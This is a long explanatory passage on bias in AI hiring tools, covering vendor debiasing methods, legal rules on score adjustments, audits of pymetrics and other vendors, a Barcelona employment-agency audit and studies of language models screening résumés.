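A vendor can also change the training data. Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, a 2026 datasheet, describes "balanced learning sets", in which each group has a balanced percentage of positive and negative examples. The company also says that HiredScore ignores university names and hobbies, never uses exact addresses and sorts commuting distances into broad ranges such as 0–25 miles. Workday says it keeps demographic data separate from the scoring system and removes features correlated with that data. An earlier datasheet, *Responsible AI at HiredScore*, said that the company removed what the software had learned from recruiters' past decisions if it biased selection rates. The 2026 version no longer lists this step. Neither datasheet gives figures on how well the methods work.

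In the earlier hiring example, recruiters hired 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, although 400 of each were suitable. The vendor could balance this data by randomly dropping 400 of the women's rejected applications, leaving 120 hires among 600 women, which matches the men's 20%. A model whose only useful information is a perfect proxy for sex would then score everyone 0.20, so the gap between men's and women's scores would disappear.

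But if the applications include a work test that identifies suitable people, balancing only narrows the gap. The data still include about 153 suitable women whom the recruiters rejected, along with the 120 they hired, so the model scores suitable women 120 ÷ 273 = 0.44, up from 0.30. Suitable men still score 0.50. An employer that fills its places from the top of the list would still take all the suitable men before any suitable women.

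Balancing can also overcorrect. If only 240 of the women had been suitable and recruiters had hired half the suitable people of each sex, the same procedure would give suitable women a score of 0.65 and suitable men 0.50. The right correction depends on how many people in each group were suitable, which hiring records don't show.

In a test described in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Sariola and colleagues used a similar method on data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. After they equalized the share of positive labels across groups, their models looked unbiased by the usual measures. But when they corrected the bias in the test labels, a gap of 10 percentage points remained, and in some conditions the measured discrimination reversed direction.

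### Why vendors don't score each group separately

The simplest way to equalize selection rates is to compare applicants only with others in their own group and pass the same share of each group, such as the top 30%. This also preserves the ranking within each group, which removing features may not.

The US Employment Service used to do this with the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test it had developed in the 1940s. The agency reported each applicant's score as a percentile within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic or other). A Black applicant who outscored 70% of Black test-takers therefore got the same reported score as someone in the "other" group who outscored 70% of that group, even if their raw scores were far apart.

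The Justice Department challenged the score adjustments in 1986 as disparate treatment. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the Justice and Labor Departments reached opposite conclusions about whether they were legal and fair. In 1989 a National Academies committee recommended that the adjustments continue in some form, because without them the test would reject more minority applicants who could do the job.

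A test can reject a larger share of one group's good workers even when it predicts performance equally well for both groups. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance in each group, and one group scores one standard deviation lower on average. That group's expected performance is then only 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the cut-off passes half of the higher-scoring group, and a good worker is anyone who performs above the higher-scoring group's average, the test rejects 40% of the good workers in that group and about 75% of those in the other.

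Congress banned separate norms in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results based on any trait that Title VII protects.

Vendors therefore use protected traits while building a model but not while scoring applicants. In the penalty example, the vendor needs to know which of the eight employees are women to find the weights. The finished formula contains only experience and the game, so a man and a woman with the same answers get the same score. Rottman and colleagues argue that this avoids disparate treatment. In 2019, Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court challenge to such methods, and *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts explicitly accept some of them.

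Rulings on older exams suggest that the legal risk of reducing bias depends on when it is done. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by white and Latino police officers against Nassau County, New York, which had redesigned its entrance exam to reduce adverse impact. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. To do so legally, the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A vendor that adjusts a model before anyone applies is in a position more like Nassau County's, and this is probably less risky than rejecting the model's results after seeing who passed, which is more like what New Haven did.

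### The audit of pymetrics

In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car. In 2020, the company had paid for the audit by Wilson and colleagues described earlier, which tested its four-fifths checks.

The auditors examined the files for seven completed models. Pymetrics chose five at random from its work in the previous six months. It added a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing, and a seventh that it supplied along with the model's data. The software used the impact ratio at the 70th percentile to search for a fair model, then tested the final model at both the 50th and 70th percentiles for men, women and five racial and ethnic groups. The models did not use sex, race or ethnicity as inputs.

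The auditors also posed as a dishonest client and fed the software invented data on high performers to see if a biased model could pass the bias tests. Sometimes the software still found a model that met the rule. When it didn't, the tests flagged the model as biased and the process stopped.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the audit's limits. They had the underlying data for only one model, so they could recheck only that model's numbers. Its impact ratio stayed above 0.8 at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but this doesn't show whether the ratio would stay above 0.8 if a client selected only the top tenth of candidates.

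The auditors had also agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. Testing race and sex only separately can hide a large gap. If each group has 100 applicants and a tool passes 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women, the impact ratio is 0.91 both for women against men and for Black applicants against white applicants. But Black women pass at only 0.67 times the rate of white women or Black men. Pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations, according to the audit, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognize could have created grounds for a legal dispute.

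*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountable AI done well. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* is more sceptical of early hiring audits, and concludes that auditing won't produce accountability on its own because of the incentives involved. The pymetrics audit is good evidence that the company's code did what the company said it did. It can't show how the models treated real applicants, because that requires records from after deployment.

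### How much accuracy does it cost?

Rottman and colleagues give the clearest figures on the trade-off. They used recorded video interviews from 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organization. Human raters had scored the interviews for use in hiring. The organization hired 13,518 of the applicants and had a later rating of each hire's quality as an instructor. The researchers trained models to predict these later ratings from 16,285 features of the interview transcripts, then tested the models on the 30% of applicants left out of the training.

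The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and the ratings, and how far Black applicants' average score was below white applicants'. The last two columns convert that gap into impact ratios, assuming scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap in standard deviations | Impact ratio if half of white applicants pass | Impact ratio if a fifth pass |
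|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.240 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.488 | 0.071 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 features removed | 0.509 | 0.343 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The penalty works better than deleting features. With β = 10, it leaves about the same gap as removing 4,000 features, but the correlation is 0.488 instead of 0.418. The strongest penalty also cut the gap between applicants over and under 40 from 0.52 standard deviations to 0.03.

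The corrections make the model's predictions only a little less accurate. By the formula given earlier, about 69% of people with above-median scores from the uncorrected model would also get above-median ratings, compared with 66% under the strongest penalty and 64% with 4,000 features removed. These results come from a single employer, though, and the researchers all worked for the vendor. HireVue's software estimated each applicant's race, sex and age from their name and a still from the video, and was reportedly right about ethnicity 87% of the time. The researchers think these errors made the gaps look smaller and the corrections less effective than they would be with applicants' own answers.

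The correction also makes the model worse by the psychologists' standard of predictive bias. Black teachers' ratings were on average 0.44 standard deviations below white teachers'. The uncorrected model already overestimated Black teachers' ratings by 0.13 standard deviations relative to white teachers', and the strongest penalty raised this to 0.42. Rottman and colleagues reply that the larger overestimate would be desirable if the gap in ratings came from biased measurement, but less so if it reflected real differences in performance. They can't tell from their data which it was.

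### What these methods leave untouched

Equal selection rates don't correct bias in the labels. Suppose supervisors underrate mothers but no other women. A penalty on the gap between men and women could close it by giving more weight to a feature common among women without children, while leaving mothers near the bottom. Adding a penalty can change the weights a lot. One feature in Rottman and colleagues' model counted slightly against applicants until the researchers added a penalty, and then counted in their favour because that narrowed the gaps.

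The order of applicants within a group can get worse too. In the call-centre example, the records suggest that a woman with experience who failed the game will earn a higher rating than a woman without experience who passed, but at β = 16 the model ranks her lower. The law allows this method but forbids separate norms, which would have kept the two women in the right order. Raghavan and colleagues point out that vendors have little incentive to check how well a tool ranks people within each group, because the four-fifths rule doesn't cover it.

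A vendor can't measure a gap for a trait that nobody records. Employers rarely ask applicants about sexual orientation, for example. Official data on race and sex may also become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers disclose their workforce's demographics. The law firm Seyfarth notes that employers must still file these reports until the agency considers public comments and issues a final rule. Because the reports cover employees, ending them wouldn't stop a vendor from surveying applicants, as pymetrics did, but fewer employers may keep data to compare with the answers.

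The test sample may also differ from the people who apply. If half the men and half the women in a vendor's database have call-centre experience, the original call-centre model with a cut-off of 3.5 passes equal shares of both, for an impact ratio of 1.00. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women who apply to the client have experience, the ratio falls to 0.50.

Pymetrics' test sample came from people who had already applied for other jobs through its games. More than 75% of players answered its demographic survey. The company told its auditors, Wilson and colleagues, that its models covered jobs in 35 of the 98 minor groups in the US government's classification of occupations. They found this fairly reassuring, but couldn't confirm that the sample resembled any particular client's applicants. Retesting on real applicants can catch bias that the sample missed, but only after the model has rejected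 some of them.

### Does cheap bias removal oblige employers to use it?

In the last step of a disparate impact case, the court considers whether the employer could easily have used an alternative with less adverse impact. Finding one used to be hard, since it might mean designing a new exam. With a model that has thousands of features, a vendor can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. Raghavan and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this might create a legal imperative to search for a version with less adverse impact, because a plaintiff could argue that the employer had an easy way to avoid the disparity.

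Later work developed this suggestion into a fuller argument. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Pauline Kim, Mingwei Hsu and others, starts from the finding that a prediction problem almost always has many models that are equally accurate overall but score the same person differently. Some of these models will have less adverse impact than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that it makes little sense to call a model necessary when a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. It concludes that employers should have to make a reasonable search themselves. This would shift much of the work of searching away from plaintiffs, who rarely have access to the model or its data. Black et al. (2024) develop the case at length in a law review article.

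In the teaching data, a penalty of β = 0.3 cut the Black–white gap by a third and lowered the correlation with ratings by only 0.013, which could be due to chance. It is hard to see why an employer should be free to ignore that version, but its impact ratio would still be well below 0.8. Meeting the four-fifths rule at the stricter cut-off requires a stronger penalty, which reduces accuracy by more than chance is likely to explain, and the law has no formula for how much loss is acceptable.

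Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition of such an algorithm is adequate and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for one, but show that these limits are weak in a formal sense, so they don't excuse a firm from trying.

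A vendor that searches many models for a fairer one can also find one that looks fairer only by luck. Suppose it tests 20 models on 100 people from each of two groups, and every model would really pass 50% of one group and 40% of the other. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best-looking model would, on average, appear to close the 10-point gap. The effect would usually be smaller because models that score the same people make overlapping errors. The vendor should still retest the chosen model on people who weren't used in the search.

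Employers may also hesitate for a legal reason. King and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, find that leaving plaintiffs to identify less discriminatory alternatives has not led employers to adopt them. They argue that well-meaning employers hold back because anti-discrimination laws also protect the majority, and a rejected white or male applicant could sue over a model that the employer chose for its effect on minorities or women. This worry is weaker when the alternative is just as accurate and the employer adopts it before anyone applies. But many tools could meet the four-fifths rule only if the employer gave up accuracy to close the gap between groups, which makes the worry stronger.

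## What do records from deployed tools show?

Records from a tool in everyday use show what it did to applicants, which experiments and tests on old data can only suggest. Vendors rarely share such records. The largest set that independent researchers have analyzed covers December 2018 to December 2022 and was given to Bommasani and colleagues by pymetrics.

### Four million applications through one vendor

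The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each application, the researchers had the position, the employer, the model and its score, and the applicant's race and sex if volunteered. They did not have names or records of whom the employers hired.

Under the agreement, pymetrics could read any paper 30 days before publication and ask the researchers to remove the company's confidential information. If the findings were negative, it could also start fixing the problem and have the paper describe those efforts. The researchers couldn't pass the data on and had to delete it when their access ended on December 31, 2025, so rechecking their results would require a new agreement. Harver, which owns pymetrics, didn't respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*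 (2026).

Only 40% of applicants gave their race. Of the applicants who named a country, about a third lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to every position with enough data, regardless of location, so US law may not cover some of the gaps they found.

### Pooled and position by position

Across all positions together, the models met the four-fifths rule comfortably.

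| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own earlier analysis, which also pooled data across clients. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is at best an incomplete reading of the Uniform Guidelines, which apply to each job separately. A model that recommends many applicants for warehouse jobs does not help someone applying for a finance job.

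A small example shows what pooling can hide. Suppose a vendor screens for two positions:

| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 | 180 (60%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 100 | 30 (30%) | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 0.875 |

The finance model recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white ones, yet the pooled ratio is well above 0.8. If the warehouse model had favoured Black applicants, recommending 70% of them, the pooled ratio would be exactly 1.00.

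When the researchers tested each position separately, they counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, corrected | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
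| Share of the group's applications going to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last three rows use a correction for multiple tests. At the usual 5% level, about 39 of the 772 tests for Black applicants would be significant by chance alone. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a stricter threshold than a single test would, so that only about 5% of the findings, or about four of the 82, should be false alarms. The researchers add that the uncorrected count may matter as much to a regulator, who can pick one employer and test its positions alone.

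Press coverage has sometimes misreported these figures. Even the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but it is the share of applications from Black applicants.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for the flagged positions at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or 25 points. The flagged positions drew an average of 488 Black applicants each, so most of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. About 19 of the 82 positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications.

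Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the difference from the pooled result using the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. She calls this "roughly the pattern we found" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). The published figures fit dilution better, as in the first version of the example. The shortfall of 11,513 comes to 7.4 points when spread over all Black applications, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants. Large gaps in the other direction seem to have been rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

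Grouping positions by occupation still hides most of the problem:

| Occupation | Positions tested | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 17% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 15% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 14% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25% |

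Only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8, and it has just eight positions. The table covers fewer than half of the 772 positions because most had no occupation code.

Men and women fared much the same, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. The figures are higher for race and sex combined, which the 2020 audit of pymetrics did not examine, than for race alone. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. Some of that increase comes from the method, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the top group's rate by chance.

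Testing each position separately produces weak tests for positions with few applicants. If a model recommends 60% of 300 white applicants, it can recommend 13 of 30 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72, without the gap reaching significance. Some of the 690 positions that weren't flagged for Black applicants may therefore still have large gaps. A small gap that exists in every position may show up only in pooled data, so a vendor has reason to report both pooled results and results for each position.

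### The same people rejected everywhere

Someone whom one employer turns down can normally try another. Bommasani and colleagues tested how far this holds when the same vendor screens for both. They compared how often people failed to get a single recommendation with how often this would happen if each position decided independently:

P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the share of applicants recommended for the first position, s₂ the share for the second, and so on up to k positions. If the shares for three positions are 70%, 50% and 40%, independent decisions would leave 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9% of applicants without any recommendation. If the three models' rejections overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 30%.

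In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions, or about 3,600 people, got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, roughly 3% would have got none. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation, but only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so that 4% is about 21 people. The researchers also calculated a baseline from the recommendation rates of the positions each person chose, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline at every number of applications.

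Some of the overlap arose because employers shared a model. At least 142 pairs of employers did, and an applicant to both would get the same score twice, but few people applied to such a pair. More often, the overlap arose because different models gave similar weights to the same stored game results. The study counts positions rather than employers, so some of these people may have applied several times to one company.

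Independence between models is a useful baseline but a poor standard of fairness, because good models would also agree about weak candidates. Suppose 83% of models would recommend each person in one half of the applicants, and 33% would recommend each person in the other half. The average recommendation rate would be 58%, and about 10% of people who make four applications would get no recommendations. Both figures match the real data. The second half might lack skills that most of these jobs require, or the models might mark them down for a way of playing the games that has nothing to do with work. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

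To support their baseline, they treated Kline and colleagues' fictitious applications with the same name and personal details as one applicant, and found the independent rejections mentioned earlier. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally attractive. Employers had few real differences between applicants to agree about, so their decisions would look nearly independent whoever made them. The comparison doesn't show that recruiters at different companies would disagree about real applicants, whose records vary much more.

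The researchers also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. A model always produces the same output for the same input, so pymetrics could score a random sample of applicants with models that had never scored them before. The simulation covered 939 people and 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models, about 11% of the total.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers drew each person's applications from the models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had faced. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. It took 25 applications for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

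That 0.1% is an average, and some people would need to send more applications. If only 11% of models would recommend someone, that person would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations from 25 models picked at random. A recommendation also only means that a recruiter sees the application.

### What the study can't settle

The researchers note that pymetrics used games, so its results may not carry over to vendors that score résumés. They had no evidence on validity and couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost. They also didn't know how recruiters used the recommendations.

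Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing data on race led them to undercount adverse impact, because they left out affected people who didn't report their race and couldn't test positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported theirs. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

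They also worry that publishing unfavourable results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

### The audits that vendors publish

Vendors' own audits usually pool all their data, partly because New York City's audit law allows them to combine data from many employers. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarizes the auditing firm BABL AI's July 2025 audit of data from 2024. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and every other racial group's rate was at least 0.91 times that.

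Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four main groups in the 2018–2022 records. The models may have improved since then, but the pooled rate can also rise when people apply for different jobs. In the two-position example, if 50 of the Black finance applicants had applied to the warehouse instead, the pooled rate for Black applicants would have risen from 52.5% to 56% without any change to either model. According to the summary for clients, the results "indicate that our assessments are fair", but the auditors state that they did not certify the model as free of bias. Race was unknown for 317,513 people, two thirds of the total.

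Other vendors publish similar figures, though it isn't clear that they train their scores on clients' past hires. Idiro Analytics' *Fit Score Gen 1 AEDT Audit Report* (2026) covers 12.5 million applications to 260,985 postings, all scored by the vendor Phenom. The auditors sensibly counted applicants as selected if they scored above the median for their own posting, but then combined all the postings into one set of ratios. Postings averaged 48 applications, so most were probably too small to test alone, but the auditors could have tested the large ones or reported each employer separately. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* gives ratios for 15.4 million candidates and excludes another 85.6 million whose race was unknown.

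Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* describes a narrower analysis of the company's own hiring, which an outside firm, Secretariat, completed in March 2026. Spotlight gives each applicant a grade from A to D. Secretariat used applications that US residents submitted between September 2025 and February 2026 for jobs in the New York City area. It kept the five job profiles with the most applications and excluded applicants who gave no race or sex, or gave conflicting answers. It found no evidence of disparate impact.

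Real applicants to one employer provide a better test than a vendor's whole database, but five job profiles are a small sample. If 10.6% of positions had adverse impact, as at pymetrics, there would be a 57% chance of finding none in five positions picked at random. The jobs with the most applicants may also differ from the rest. Workday cautions that results may differ with other job requirements, candidates and settings. For instance, results depend heavily on whether a client's recruiters review only candidates graded A or also those graded B.

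Spotlight may also reveal little about what hiring algorithms inherit from their training data. HiredScore describes it as a "smart mirror" that compares candidates' submissions with the employer's written requirements. If so, the main risk is a biased job posting, which HiredScore says its software neither edits nor overrides. But an earlier HiredScore datasheet mentioned correcting what the software had learned from recruiters' past decisions, so some versions probably did learn from them.

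### An employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered*, the August 2026 audit mentioned earlier, examined Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which finds candidates for employers through a platform called TalentClue. The audit followed candidates through several stages of hiring, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

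TalentClue didn't disclose its matching and ranking method to the agency or the auditors. The method might be a plain keyword search, so it isn't established that the tool used a model trained on past outcomes. An analyst at the agency turned each vacancy into filters and search terms, reviewed the results and chose the shortlist. The available filters included age and sex, and nobody recorded which ones the analysts used.

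Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. As with pymetrics, the overall figure hid gaps further down:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
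| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Men and women did about equally well in vacancies paying less than €15,000. The parity among people hired is less certain than it looks, because the agency didn't systematically collect employers' final decisions.

The auditors argue that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because analysts chose whom to match with each vacancy. But the data didn't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and analysts may have had good reasons for some choices. Elsewhere, the auditors accept that they can't separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts.

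The data include no one aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Even this gap could have several causes: older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The gap also narrowed over time, which an audit of a single year would have missed. In 2017 the agency's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, and by 2022 the difference was about 1.3 points. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same years, which leaves less room for a gap measured in points.

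### Tracing a gap to its cause

A gap in recommendations doesn't reveal whether a model inherited it from past hires. At pymetrics, a ratio of 0.5 for one finance position could have arisen in several ways:

- The client's managers underrated Black employees, so few were among the high performers whose play the model copied.
- The client had rated people fairly but had hired few Black employees to begin with.
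- The games picked up something related to race but not to the job. Bana suggests that a balloon-popping game meant to measure appetite for risk may work differently for someone living near the poverty line.
- Black applicants for this position differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model before launch.
- The groups differed in a trait that the job really requires.

The first two would be inheritance, and the others could occur even with perfectly fair labels. Bana suspects that proxies in the games and a lack of diversity among clients' employees both contribute, but told Smith that the study has no causal evidence.

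A vendor could narrow down the cause of a gap by scoring the same people with several clients' models for the same kind of job, much as the researchers did in their simulation. If every model produced a similar gap, the games or the sample of people would be the likelier source. If only one client's model produced it, the vendor should look at which employees that client had chosen. It could then retrain the model with high performers chosen by a different measure, such as sales, and see whether the gap shrank.

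None of this would show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana recommends that employers regularly advance a small random sample of people the tool would reject and track how they perform. Employers would also have to link their screening and performance records, which Bana says they typically keep in separate systems.

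## Do language models avoid the problem?

An employer can keep the flaws in its own records out of a screening tool by not training on those records. General language models, the kind behind chatbots, make this practical. The employer gives the model a job description, a résumé and an instruction such as "rate this applicant from 1 to 100", and gets a score without supplying any data on past hires.

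### Where the associations come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, including what people have written about jobs and who does them. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions, partly by training it on examples of good answers. Neither stage uses the call centre's records, so the model can't copy the supervisors' prejudices, but it also has no evidence about who does well there.

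In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training to find out which stage introduces bias. For each of 76 graduate occupations, they built ten pairs of candidate profiles and asked the models whom to call back. They then varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. After post-training, the models relied more on skills, degrees and job titles. They also became less favourable to older applicants, by 3.6 percentage points on average, with drops in eight of the ten models. Among the post-trained models, the gap between applicants over 45 and those under 35 ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points.

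One developer, AllenAI, had published intermediate versions of its model, which showed that the shift came from training on example answers. That step also improved the model's use of qualifications more than any other. One weakness of the age result is that the researchers changed only the graduation date in each profile, so older candidates may have seemed to have achieved less for their age.

### How a client's history gets back in

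An employer's past hiring decisions can still influence a language model through the prompt. Suppose 90% of an employer's past hires were men, and it pastes five randomly chosen résumés from those hires into the prompt as examples of success. There is a 59% chance that all five belong to men, and the model may treat whatever they share as a sign of quality.

Fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on a client's own data, brings back much more of the problem. Fine-tuning on hiring decisions produces another supervised model, with the same exposure to label bias. The model may also pick up proxies that simpler models miss, as a language model did in Parasurama and Sedoc's experiment.

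Bias can also enter through the client's criteria, as when a manager asks for "people like our top performers" or lists traits that current staff happen to share. Even ordinary company text can change the results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with prompts under which models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no gap by race or sex. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though every prompt warned against bias.

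Those gaps favoured Black and female candidates, so the models weren't copying employers' usual prejudice. But a client could change who passes without mentioning race or sex. Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing how the models represent race and sex internally. A client can't make that edit to a model it reaches only through a vendor's website.

The wording of job postings also matters in other kinds of software. In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) studied a recommendation system whose matches depended on biased language in job specifications. They trained a language model to rewrite the specifications to reach a more diverse set of candidates.

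### A comparison with a fitted model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, July 2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a supervised model trained on hiring data. All four authors worked for Eightfold, which makes Match Score. They used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details, and gave the language models no examples or extra training.

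The AUC measures how accurately each model ranked candidates, with an on-site interview, an offer or a hire counted as success. The impact ratios count a candidate as passing if they scored at or above the model's median, and the table gives the lowest ratio for any group.

| Model | AUC | Ratio by sex | Ratio by race | Ratio by race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
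| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The accuracy figures measure agreement with earlier recruiters, which gives an advantage to a model trained on recruiters' decisions. The data also came from Eightfold's own audit, so some recruiters may have seen Match Score's rating before they decided.

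The low ratios by race mainly reflect gaps other than the one between Black and white applicants. In Anzenberg and colleagues' full breakdown for two of the language models, Black applicants passed at 0.96 times the white rate under GPT-4o and 0.94 times under Llama 4 Maverick. Both models passed Asian applicants most often and Native American applicants least often, and Llama 4 Maverick also passed Hispanic applicants at a low rate. The applicants were real people with different qualifications who had applied for different jobs, so the gaps alone can't show that a model treated equal candidates differently.

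The paper attributes the gaps to bias in the language models, but its data can't establish that. The paper still gives good reason to doubt that a model will pass groups at similar rates just because it has never seen a client's records. Match Score's better result doesn't mean that fitted models are generally fairer, since Eightfold had built safeguards against bias into it.

### Changing only the name

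Researchers can hold qualifications constant by giving a model the same résumé under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) did this with 14 models, using real job postings and about 24,000 pairs of applications per model. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white or male names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Several others favoured Black names, including GLM-5.1 (by 1.6 percentage points) and Qwen3.5 (by 1.0). Kline and colleagues found a larger gap in the opposite direction among large employers, which favoured white names by 2.1 points.

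Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, along with Qwen3.5. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a gap after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a gap much above half a point. Ratings were higher for Black names by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance.

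Other tests still find gaps between groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but telling the models to be fair was not enough to remove it. Most of the ten models that Bone and colleagues tested also tended to favour Black and female names.

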